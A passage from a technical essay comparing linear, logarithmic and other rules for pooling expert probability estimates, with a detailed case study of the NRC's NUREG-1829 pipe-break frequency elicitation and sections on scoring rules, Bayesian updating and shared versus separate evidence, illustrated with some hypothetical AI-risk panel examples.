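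The effect is already large with two experts. If A stays the same and B's error factor falls from 10 to 3 (σ = 0.67), A's share of the influence drops from 50% to 19%, and the logarithmic pool's median drops from 10⁻⁵ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The pool's mean is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and its 95th percentile is 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. That percentile is below 10⁻⁵, a value A is 95% sure the frequency exceeds, even though the pool nominally gives A half the weight. The pool assigns a probability of less than one in a trillion to a frequency above 10⁻³.

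The linear pool's median also falls, to 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. But its mean stays at 1.34 × 10⁻⁴, its 95th percentile at 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, and its chance of exceeding 10⁻³ at 2.5%.

Because of this effect, the logarithmic pool does not always have the lower mean. If A is the more confident expert, with an error factor of 2, and B keeps an error factor of 10, the logarithmic mean is 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the linear mean is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

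Giving the more certain expert more influence makes sense if their narrow range reflects better evidence. With human experts, it may reflect only overconfidence, in which case the logarithmic pool gives extra influence to someone whose range should have been wider.

In the extreme case, an expert who gives a value zero probability vetoes it. The logarithmic pool then also gives it zero, however small the expert's weight, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A veto can also raise the pooled risk estimate. If one expert's distribution starts at 10⁻⁵, the pool excludes every lower frequency, however likely the other experts think it is.

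In logarithmic pooling, a probability close to zero pulls the result strongly toward zero. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%, whereas the linear pool is 25%.

Some rules lie between the two pools. Koliander and colleagues describe one, the Hölder pool, which raises each density to a power α, takes the weighted average, raises the result to the power 1/α, and rescales. Setting α = 1 gives the linear pool, and as α shrinks towards zero the result approaches the logarithmic pool. At α = ½ with two equally weighted experts, the result is a mixture of A's curve, B's curve and the logarithmic pool. For the original A and B, the shares are 40%, 40% and 21%, the mean is 1.12 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance of exceeding 10⁻³ is 2.0%. These results are much closer to the linear pool's than to the logarithmic pool's. Setting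 α = ½ also removes the veto, because any positive α keeps every value that at least one expert considers possible.

### Calculations that resemble the pools

Quantile averaging is the easiest method to confuse with a pool. The linear pool averages the heights of the experts' cumulative curves at each frequency, while quantile averaging averages the frequencies at each height. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls the two methods vertical and horizontal averaging.

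The analyst can average either the percentiles themselves (the raw scale) or their logarithms (the log scale). The next table compares these two averages with the linear and logarithmic pools, first for the original experts and then with B's error factor reduced to 3.

| Method | Median, B's error factor 10 | Mean, B's error factor 10 | Median, B's error factor 3 | Mean, B's error factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
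| Linear pool | 10⁻⁵ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Logarithmic pool | 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Quantile averaging, raw scale | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Quantile averaging, log scale | 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Geometric mean of the experts' means | none | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | none | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* reports that averaging quantiles on the raw scale always gives the same mean as the linear pool, but a lower variance. In the original example, quantile averaging gives a 95th percentile of 5.05 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the linear pool, and a 1.6% chance of exceeding 10⁻³, compared with 2.5%. The medians differ by a factor of five, so an analyst who averages the experts' medians and calls the result the median of a linear pool has made a substantial error.

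On the log scale, quantile averaging gives the same distribution as the logarithmic pool when all the experts have the same error factor, which is probably why people mix them up. Busetti notes in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts* that for normal distributions one can average the parameters. For lognormals on the log scale, that means averaging the logarithms of the medians and averaging the σ's, so an expert's confidence has no effect on the median. When B's error factor falls to 3, the median stays at 10⁻⁵ with quantile averaging but moves towards B's with the logarithmic pool. The 95th percentile is then 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ with log-scale quantile averaging, almost six times the logarithmic pool's 9.5 × 10⁻⁶.

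Quantile averaging keeps the shape of the experts' curves, so two normal curves average to one normal curve with a single peak, however far apart they are. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) regards this as an advantage if the shape was a real belief and a drawback if it was only a working assumption. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the averaged curve's density at each percentile is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities there, which lies close to the smallest of them. Fakoor and colleagues show that the resulting tail is thinner than the heaviest tail on the panel, at least for well-behaved curves such as the normal. In a risk report, quantile averaging can therefore hide one expert's concern about extreme outcomes, as the logarithmic pool can.

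The geometric mean of the experts' means is another calculation that matches the logarithmic pool only when the error factors are equal. With B's error factor at 3, it is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than five times the mean of the logarithmic pool. Reconciling the two requires knowing each expert's σ, so readers can't tell which one a report used if it describes its method as "the geometric mean".

Some analysts use the median, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents as a pooling method that is less sensitive to outliers. For the three experts in the yes/no example who said 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the median is 1% and the logarithmic pool is 1.03%, so the two methods appear to agree. If the lowest answer falls to 0.01%, the median remains 1% while the logarithmic pool falls to 0.48%. The median doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so it also remains 1% if the highest answer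 rises from 10% to 90%. With only two experts, the median is the midpoint of their answers, and the analyst still has to choose between the raw and the log scale.

### Taking the mean before or after pooling

Many reports need only one number from each expert. With the linear pool, they can average the experts' means, because the result equals the mean of the pooled distribution whatever the shapes of the experts' curves. Here both are 1.35 × 10⁻⁴.

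With the logarithmic pool, the order changes the answer. De Carvalho and colleagues use an example from Savchuk and Martz (1994) in which four experts estimate the probability that a piece of equipment survives. Their mean estimates are 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%, and a beta distribution represents each expert's uncertainty. The distribution's two parameters, a and b, act roughly like counts of past successes and failures, and its mean is a / (a + b). The logarithmic pool is another beta distribution, whose a and b are weighted averages of the experts' parameters.

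With equal weights, three calculations give the following chances of survival:

- Linear pool, in either order: 83.8%
- Logarithmic pool of the four distributions, then the mean: 7.96 / (7.96 + 0.90) = 89.9%
- Logarithmic pool of the four means, using the odds formula: 86.3%

The chance of failure is therefore 16%, 10% or 14%, depending on the calculation. The second gives the lowest figure because the most optimistic expert is also the surest (a = 18.1, against 8.3 for the next highest), and the logarithmic pool of the distributions takes confidence into account. The third uses only the means, so it leaves out the experts' confidence. Neither the second nor the third is a mistake, but "we used logarithmic pooling" could refer to either.

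Chances of exceeding a threshold behave in the same way. A gives a 5% chance that the frequency is above 10⁻³, and B gives a 0.00004% chance. Their average is 2.5%, which matches the linear pool of the full curves. Pooling the two chances logarithmically, as a yes/no question, gives about 0.015%, but pooling the full curves logarithmically gives 0.05%, more than three times as much. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* states the general result that, with more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

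With a linear pool, averaging the experts' means or probabilities gives the same result as pooling their distributions first and then computing the mean or probability. This does not hold for percentiles. The average of A's and B's 95th percentiles is 5.05 × 10⁻⁴, but the linear pool's 95th percentile is 6.0 × 10⁻⁴. To get a pooled percentile, the analyst needs each expert's full distribution.

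## A nuclear case: pipe-break frequencies under three aggregation methods

The NRC's study of broken reactor pipes, NUREG-1829, began in 2002 and published its final report in 2008. Its analysts applied three aggregation methods to one panel's answers and published all three sets of results. For one class of break, the highest mean was 42 times the lowest, although the medians from those two methods differed by less than a factor of two.

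### Why NRC needed a frequency

Water carries heat away from a reactor's core, and a broken pipe can let that water escape. US rules require operators to show that emergency cooling would cope even if the largest pipe broke completely and coolant poured from both ends. Engineers widely consider such a break extremely unlikely, and in 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners told their staff to develop an alternative rule based on risk.

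*Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), a letter to the NRC's chairman from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes the staff's plan to use an expert panel's frequency estimates to choose a smaller "transition break size" for the alternative rule. One candidate was the break size with a mean frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year, or once in 100,000 reactor-years.

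The staff could not estimate that frequency by counting past breaks, because no reactor of the relevant types had ever had a large one. Computer models of cracking pipes did not help much either, since pipes can fail in too many ways.

### From twelve panelists to group estimates

The twelve panelists came from reactor vendors, a utility, national laboratories, engineering consultancies, and Swedish and German safety organisations. Some first calculated break frequencies for a few base cases, which were particular pipes under fully specified conditions. Each panelist then estimated how many times more or less often other pipes and components would break than a base case, giving a middle, a low and a high value for each ratio. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, approved of the ratios because people are poor at estimating very small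 probabilities directly.

NRC staff interviewed each panelist for a day, and the panelists could revise their answers afterwards. The staff then added up each panelist's answers to get a total frequency for each of six break sizes, from a half-inch opening to a complete break of the largest pipe. They did this separately for boiling-water reactors, where the coolant turns to steam in the reactor vessel, and pressurized-water reactors, where high pressure keeps it liquid. The totals leave out earthquakes and stuck valves.

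Each panelist now had a median, a mean, and 5th and 95th percentiles for every break size they had covered. The staff combined these in three ways.

- **Geometric mean.** The group's 95th percentile is the nth root of the product of the n panelists' 95th percentiles. The staff treated the medians, means and 5th percentiles in the same way.
- **Arithmetic mean.** This is the same procedure with ordinary averages.
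- **Mixture distribution.** This is the linear pool with equal weights, which the staff computed from split lognormals fitted to each panelist's percentiles.

The geometric-mean method averages the experts' quantiles on the log scale, which is different from logarithmic pooling. NRC also tried the panel's median and a trimmed geometric mean, but its published alternatives don't include a logarithmic pool.

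Averaging each statistic separately can produce a group mean and percentiles that don't belong to any single distribution. NRC checked this by recalculating the group mean from the group percentiles, and the results differed from the original means by less than 40%.

### The same answers, three results

The table gives the estimated frequency of breaks larger than 7 inches in boiling-water reactors, per reactor per year, before any correction for overconfidence. The mean and 95th percentile in the first row are the mixture's figures divided by NRC's published ratios.

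| Method | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Mixture distribution | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The arithmetic mean and the mixture share a mean, as they must, but their medians are 40 times apart.

The next table gives the mixture's figure divided by the geometric-mean figure for every break size.

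| Break larger than (boiling-water) | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Break larger than (pressurized-water) | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | ½ inch | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1⅞ inches | 0.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1⅝ inches | 1.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 3¼ inches | 0.7 | 14 | 10 | 3 inches | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 7 inches | 0.6 | 42 | 30 | 7 inches | 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
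| 18 inches | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 14 inches | 1.5 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 41 inches | 2.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 31 inches | 1.4 | 26 | 42 |

The medians agree to within a factor of two in eleven of the twelve rows. The means are also fairly close for half-inch breaks, where the panelists could draw on real events. The means differ most where one or two panelists gave estimates far above the rest.

At 7 inches in boiling-water reactors, one panelist, whom the report calls C, dominated the mixture mean. C worried about corrosion cracking in the large recirculation pipes and expected that a pipe that failed would go straight to a large break. C therefore gave nearly the same frequency for breaks above 1⅞, 3¼ and 7 inches, and at 7 inches C's estimate was about 100 times higher than the others'. As a result, the mixture means fall only from 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ over those three sizes, while the geometric-mean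 figures fall about eighteenfold.

If ten of the twelve panelists answered for boiling-water reactors and C supplied nearly all of the average, C's own mean estimate was about 2.6 × 10⁻³, or one such break in 400 reactor-years.

C also affects whether the estimated break frequency rises or falls as plants age. NRC published a second set of estimates for plants with 40 years of operation instead of 25. After a correction for overconfidence, the geometric-mean estimate for breaks above 7 inches rises with age, from 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.4 × 10⁻⁶. The arithmetic mean falls from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, presumably because C expected the cracking problem to ease.

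The geometric mean can also be distorted, in its case by a few very low estimates. For the largest break in boiling-water reactors, two panelists gave means about 100 times lower than everyone else's, which lowered the group's geometric mean to about a fifth of the panel's median.

### What the operating record can settle

The NRC defended the geometric mean partly by arguing that it agrees with operating experience. For small breaks in boiling-water reactors, the observed count gives a frequency of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the geometric mean and 1.4 × 10⁻³ for the mixture mean. For pressurized-water reactors, the count gives 3.6 × 10⁻³, compared with 7.3 × 10⁻³ for the geometric mean and 1.0 × 10⁻² for the mixture mean. The geometric mean is closer in both cases, but many panelists started from the same operating record, so some agreement was inevitable.

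Operating experience provides almost no information about how often large breaks occur. Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, count 574.5 years of boiling-water reactor operation between 1988 and 2007 without even a small break. That is about 638 calendar years under their assumption that the plants ran 90% of the time.

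If the true frequency of breaks above 7 inches were the mixture's 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of seeing none in 638 years would be about 85%. The chance would be over 99% at the geometric-mean figure and 19% at C's frequency of roughly 2.6 × 10⁻³. Twenty years without such a break therefore count somewhat against C, but they hardly help to choose between the two group estimates.

### The 10⁻⁵ line

The choice of aggregation method mattered because the staff were looking for the break size at which the mean frequency drops to 10⁻⁵ a year. The table gives the means after NRC's correction for overconfidence.

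| Break larger than (boiling-water) | Geometric mean | Mixture | Break larger than (pressurized-water) | Geometric mean | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | ½ inch | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 1⅞ inches | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1⅝ inches | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 3¼ inches | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 inches | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 inches | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 inches | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
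| 18 inches | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 inches | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 41 inches | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 31 inches | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

For boiling-water reactors, the smallest listed break size with a frequency below the line is 7 inches under the geometric mean and 18 inches under the mixture. Linear interpolation on logarithmic axes puts the crossings at about 5.9 and 15.5 inches, so the mixture's break has about seven times the area. For pressurized-water reactors, the smallest listed size below the line is 7 inches under both methods, though the mixture's frequency is only just below it. The interpolated crossings are 3.6 and 6.8 inches.

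The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the aggregation method here. Someone who kept the geometric mean but compared its 95th percentile with 10⁻⁵ would also choose 18 inches for boiling-water reactors, because that percentile is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 7 inches and 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ at 18 inches. Using the upper end of NRC's 95% confidence interval for the geometric-mean estimate of the mean would lead to the same choice, because that bound is 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ at 7 inches and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ at 18 inches.

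### The dispute over the method

The draft that NRC staff sent to the Advisory Committee in November 2004 relied on the geometric mean, and the committee objected. The new study averaged the experts' percentiles one by one, whereas earlier studies had averaged their whole probability distributions, which is the linear pool. The committee cited NRC's 1990 study of severe accident risks at five plants (NUREG-1150), a 1988 industry study of earthquake hazards, and the 1997 guidance on earthquake hazard analysis (NUREG/CR-6372) as examples of the earlier approach.

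The committee also objected that the draft listed several sets of results and recommended none. It wrote that this put "an extraordinary burden on the users", who seldom know the details of expert elicitation. It wanted the analysts to publish the one distribution they judged to best represent what the expert community knew.

After the staff computed the mixture distribution, the committee's second letter, *Revised Draft NUREG Report* (March 2005), was milder. The committee agreed to public release and accepted that experts on combining opinions had not agreed on the best method. It noted that the geometric mean gave a less conservative result than the mixture. It suggested choosing a break size larger than any of the sensitivity analyses gave at 10⁻⁵ a year, and requiring a justification for anything smaller. This advice avoids the argument about formulas, but in practice the method that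 gives the highest frequencies determines the choice.

Brothers, a reviewer of the draft at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, agreed with the staff because a single high estimate moves the geometric mean much less than the arithmetic mean. He argued that a group estimate should mostly reflect the majority, with some allowance for the outlier. He added that if it is bad for one forceful person to dominate a discussion, it is just as bad for one person to dominate the average because of the formula used.

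He also questioned the mixture's assumption that the panelists are equally good judges of every question. NRC describes the mixture as treating the panel as a random sample of all experts, but NRC chose panelists for their varied perspectives, which probably gives unusual views too much weight. This objection still does not justify the lower figure. If only one specialist in a hundred shared C's opinion, C's estimate would contribute about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the mean at 7 inches, which is above the 10⁻⁵ threshold.

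Brothers acknowledged the main difficulty when he wrote that the geometric mean saves needless cost *if* the outlier is an anomaly and not the truth. C had given a physical reason for the high estimate. No averaging formula can show whether that reason was good, but engineers could have checked it by studying how cracks grow in recirculation pipes.

*Public Workshop on “Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process”* (Greene, 2005) reports that the staff gave a simpler reason at the November 2005 workshop. They said they had chosen the geometric mean so that one panelist with an extreme value, high or low, would not dominate. They called the aggregation method apparently the most controversial part of the study and asked the public whether it was appropriate.

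The summary table in the final report of April 2008 uses the geometric mean, which NRC calls a reasonable representation of what the panel knew. But the report does not recommend any one set of estimates for every use. It points readers to the higher alternatives and leaves the choice to the people who apply the numbers. NRC also released each panelist's answers, so users can recompute the pool.

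The NRC understandably declined to name one figure when the results differed so much. But the committee's worry about users was also reasonable, because anyone in a hurry will copy the summary table, which holds the lowest means of the three methods.

### What became of the rule and the estimates

NRC had published the proposed alternative rule by the time of the 2005 workshop. When the staff chose transition break sizes for it, they considered all the sensitivity results as well as the summary estimates. The rule was still a proposal when the final report came out in 2008. By 2025 NRC was considering the transition break size again, this time to support a proposal to let reactors use fuel with higher enrichment.

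The NRC is still interested in rules of this kind. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would, among many other changes, widen the use of risk-informed alternatives to fixed requirements. The NRC's chairman hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

NRC keeps a standard risk model for each US commercial nuclear plant, and in 2008 Eide and colleagues used the estimates to propose break frequencies for those models. They chose the geometric-mean set because the models are meant to use central estimates and an arithmetic average would represent the highest individual answers. For breaks larger than 5 inches in boiling-water reactors, they interpolated a mean of 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ per calendar year. The same interpolation with the mixture means gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, 22 times higher. A plant's calculated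 risk from large breaks would rise by the same factor, since the model multiplies this frequency by the chance that the safety systems fail.

Two decades after the interviews, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) checked the old estimates in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* by simulating cracking in four kinds of pipe and by updating the frequencies with operating experience from 2005 to mid-2024. Both methods gave frequencies at or below the earlier estimates. In the operating-experience analysis, the estimated frequency of breaks above 7 inches was at least ten times lower, which the team attributes to better inspection, changes in water chemistry and more resistant materials.

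That analysis depended on the 2003 panel, though. To estimate how often a cracked or leaking pipe goes on to break, the team divided a target break frequency by the frequency of the earlier damage. It used the geometric mean of the panelists' results as the target. Using the mixture's higher mean instead would probably have raised the updated figures.

The simulations are more informative about C's concern, because two of the four cases were the boiling-water recirculation pipes, 12 and 28 inches wide. A few simulated 12-inch pipes produced breaks in every size category, much as C had feared, but the frequencies stayed within or below the range of the panel's base-case calculations. C's estimate looks too high for today's plants and inspections, though it may have been a fair reading of the evidence in 2003.

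## Choosing a rule by its properties and by the decision it serves

The NRC could not use operating experience to determine which aggregation method was right for large pipe breaks, and an AI risk panel usually has even less data to check its figures against. A report's author can still choose a rule by considering how each one behaves when the question or the evidence changes, and what the figure will be used for.

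### Merging outcomes

Two experts agree that the chance of a catastrophe in an AI system's first year in use is 1%, but they disagree about everything else.

| | Catastrophe | Moderate harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Expert B | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Linear pool | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.65% | 49.2% | 49.2% |

The logarithmic pool gives a catastrophe a higher probability than either expert does. If the analyst merges the last two columns into "no catastrophe", both experts give 1% to catastrophe and 99% to no catastrophe, and so do both pools.

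Rescaling causes the difference. The geometric average of 89% and 10% is only 29.8%, so the three averages add up to 0.607, and dividing by 0.607 turns 1% into 1.65%. Sharper disagreement about the other outcomes makes the effect larger. If A split the remaining 99% into 98.9% and 0.1%, and B did the reverse, the logarithmic pool would put the chance of catastrophe at 13.7%.

The number of outcome categories in a survey can therefore change the result of logarithmic pooling. An analyst who pools all five harm levels of the 272-expert survey will generally get a different probability of catastrophe from one who first merges the four levels other than "catastrophic" into a single category.

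In a linear pool, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List call this property eventwise independence and defend it partly as a protection against manipulation. The person who draws up the list of events cannot change the pooled chance of snow by adding hail to the list.

The property also requires a linear pool to give each expert the same weight for every outcome. Suppose a biologist and an economist estimate whether the year's worst AI incident will be biological, financial or neither. The biologist gives 10%, 20% and 70%, and the economist gives 2%, 5% and 93%. To reflect their expertise, we might give the biologist 90% of the weight on the biological outcome, the economist 90% on the financial one, and each of them half on "neither". The pooled probabilities are then 9.2%, 6.5% and 81.5%, which add up to 97.2%, so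 they are not a probability distribution.

Eventwise independence is also open to question. Dietrich and List see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately.

They also point out that a linear pool can link events that every expert regards as unrelated. In the earlier attack chain, expert A gave every step a probability of 0.5 and expert B gave every step 0.1. Even if both think the steps are independent, the linear pool gives any two steps together a probability of 0.13, rather than the 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) that independence would imply. The link makes sense here because A's view looks more likely to be right if the first step succeeds, which should raise the probability of the second step. The linear pool raises it from 0.30 to 0.43.

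### Updating on new evidence

The logarithmic pool has the advantage when evidence arrives after the experts have answered. Suppose that in March one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and another thinks the chance is 10%. In June the model passes a test that it would be nine times as likely to pass with the ability as without it. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by nine, so their probabilities rise to 90% and 50%.

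The analyst can pool the March answers and then update the pooled figure, or pool the experts' June answers.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool in March, then update | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Update each expert, then pool | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the update on new evidence comes before or after pooling. It raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. If the evidence multiplies every expert's odds by nine, it also multiplies the pooled odds by nine, because the weights sum to one. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity.

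Dietrich and List argue that without this property, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release information. A company with a damaging test result could release it before or after the panel reports, whichever produced the better figure. With a linear pool, the company in this example would want the experts to see the result before pooling, because that gives 0.70 instead of 0.79.

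The linear pool has a good defense against this objection. Suppose the model passes the test 90% of the time if it has the ability and 10% of the time if it does not. The first expert then expected a pass with probability 0.50 and the second with probability 0.18. The first expert predicted the result better, so that expert should gain influence. If the analyst raises the first expert's weight in proportion, from 50% to 74%, the linear pool of the June answers is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.5, which is 0.79 again.

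The linear pool is consistent if the weights change with the evidence, while the logarithmic pool is consistent if they stay fixed. Fixed weights are reasonable when they reflect long experience and one test provides little evidence about who is the better judge. They are harder to defend when the experts hold rival theories that the test was meant to distinguish.

External Bayesianity also assumes that the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. If one expert thinks a capable model is nine times as likely to pass the test as an incapable one, and the other thinks it is only twice as likely, there is no single factor to apply to the pooled figure.

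### Whether one rule can have every property

With more than two possible outcomes, only the linear pool has both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation (the group adopts any opinion all its members share). *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that the linear pool is not externally Bayesian. A rule can therefore have all three properties only if it gives one expert all the weight.

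The conflict disappears for a single yes/no question. The logarithmic pool then depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, since the other outcome's probability is one minus the event's, and it has all three properties. An author who needs only one yes/no probability can ignore the problem of merging outcomes, provided the experts answered the question in that form.

These properties single out the linear pool more clearly than the logarithmic pool. Some other rules also preserve unanimity and satisfy external Bayesianity, including versions of the logarithmic pool whose weights vary with the experts' opinions. Genest's uniqueness theorem needs further conditions, which Dietrich and List consider technical and not compelling in themselves.

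One can also reject the demand for consistency because a panel is not a person. Dietrich and List distinguish between a consensus, which every member adopts as their own opinion, and a compromise, which members use only when they act for the group. A compromise figure doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, so it need not follow Bayes' rule, and the analyst can question the panel again if new evidence arrives. This argument is reasonable for a figure that describes expert opinion on a given date. It is less convincing when a regulator uses the figure for a series of decisions, because the regulator does need to update sensibly, and someone could still time the release of evidence to influence the figure.

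### What each rule guarantees under a scoring rule

A scoring rule rewards or penalises a forecaster according to the probability they gave and what then happened. It is proper if forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. The two standard proper rules are the quadratic rule, where the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

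*From Proper Scoring Rules* introduces the pooling problem with a meteorologist who consults three equally trusted weather models about a hurricane heading for Miami. The models put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 30.7%. The table compares the penalty for each pool with the average penalty from picking one of the models at random (lower is better).

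| Forecast | Quadratic, direct hit | Quadratic, miss | Logarithmic, direct hit | Logarithmic, miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model picked at random | 0.488 | 0.188 | 1.349 | 0.532 |
| Linear pool, 35% | 0.423 | 0.123 | 1.050 | 0.431 |
| Logarithmic pool, 30.7% | 0.481 | 0.094 | 1.182 | 0.366 |

Under quadratic scoring, the linear pool scores 0.065 better than picking an expert at random, whether or not the hurricane hits. The logarithmic pool scores 0.094 better if the hurricane misses and 0.007 better if it hits. Under logarithmic scoring, the logarithmic pool scores about 0.17 better either way, while the linear pool scores 0.30 better if the hurricane hits and 0.10 better if it misses.

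The paper proves in general that each pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over a randomly chosen expert under its own scoring rule, and that this improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs. Many other proper scoring rules also have a matching pool.

The choice of pool then depends on how much the author cares about differences between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% probability, another gives it 0.1%, and the disaster happens. Their quadratic penalties are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Most people who work on rare disasters think the difference between 1% and 0.1% is important, so they have a reason to use the logarithmic pool.

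However, the guarantee is only that the pool beats a random member of the panel, which means little if every expert is badly wrong. A government's losses from choosing a safeguard also do not follow either scoring rule, so the result is most useful to an author who has an independent reason to score forecasts in one of these two ways.

### Shared and separate evidence

The right combined probability depends on how the experts reached their opinions, but the formal properties and guarantees do not. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out what has to be true about two reports for each of several formulas to give the exact probability, and checks the results by simulation.

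The linear pool is exact when the reports describe alternative cases and only one case applies. In one of their examples, a question about "Cambridge" could concern the English city or the one in Massachusetts. A claim is 30% likely to be true of one and 80% likely to be true of the other. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. A panel is in a similar position if its members rely on rival theories of how AI will develop, one theory is right, and nobody knows which.

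When the experts have separate evidence about the same case, both pools give the wrong answer because they don't add up the evidence. Suppose everyone starts from a 1% chance that an AI system has a dangerous flaw. Two experts run unrelated tests, and each test raises the chance to 10%. Both pools return 10%, as must any rule that keeps a probability all the experts share. But each test multiplied the odds by 11, so together they multiply the odds by 121, which raises the probability to 55%.

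The correct formula here multiplies the experts' odds and divides by the starting odds, so that the starting odds count only once. Multiplying without dividing gives 1.2%, which is lower than either expert's answer. Dietrich and List recommend a version of this rule, multiplicative pooling, for groups whose members have separate information. They recommend the logarithmic pool for groups whose members share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it.

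The discussion stage of an elicitation therefore matters. Experts who have shown each other their evidence are closer to the case that Dietrich and List assign to the logarithmic pool. Experts who answered alone, or who could not reveal confidential test results, may have separate evidence, which no average of their distributions will combine.

Tammet and colleagues also find that the logarithmic pool is exact when two experts with separate evidence start from even odds and each reports the square of the odds their evidence justifies, such as 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The pool takes the square root of each expert's odds and multiplies the results, which undoes the exaggeration. With ten equally weighted experts, each would have to report the tenth power of the justified odds for the pool to be exact.

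Tammet and colleagues measure the loss from using the wrong formula by imagining a bettor who splits their money between the two outcomes according to the pooled probability. The table shows how much growth the bettor loses per question, in bits, compared with someone who knows the correct probability. Losing one bit halves the bettor's money relative to that person's.

| How the two reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
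|---|---|---|---|
| Two alternative cases, one of which applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Separate evidence, starting from even odds | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| The same, but both reports exaggerate as above | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A bettor who loses 0.089 bits per question has, after 100 questions, about 1/478 as much money as the other person. The two pools have about the same loss in every row, and the larger losses come from averaging evidence that should be added up, or adding up evidence that should not. For moderate probabilities, finding out whether the experts' evidence overlaps may therefore be more useful than arguing about which average to take. The table does not show whether this holds for rare events, because every report in the simulation with separate evidence lies between 5% and 95%, where the two pools give similar results.

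Experts on a real panel usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. When Tammet and colleagues gave two sources one shared observation and one private observation each, no single exponent on the odds recovered the correct probability, and the best one still lost 0.044 bits per question. Their simulations cover only two reports on yes/no questions and assume the analyst knows how the reports arose, which an analyst with a real panel has to find out by asking the experts.

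### One alarmed expert and the expected loss

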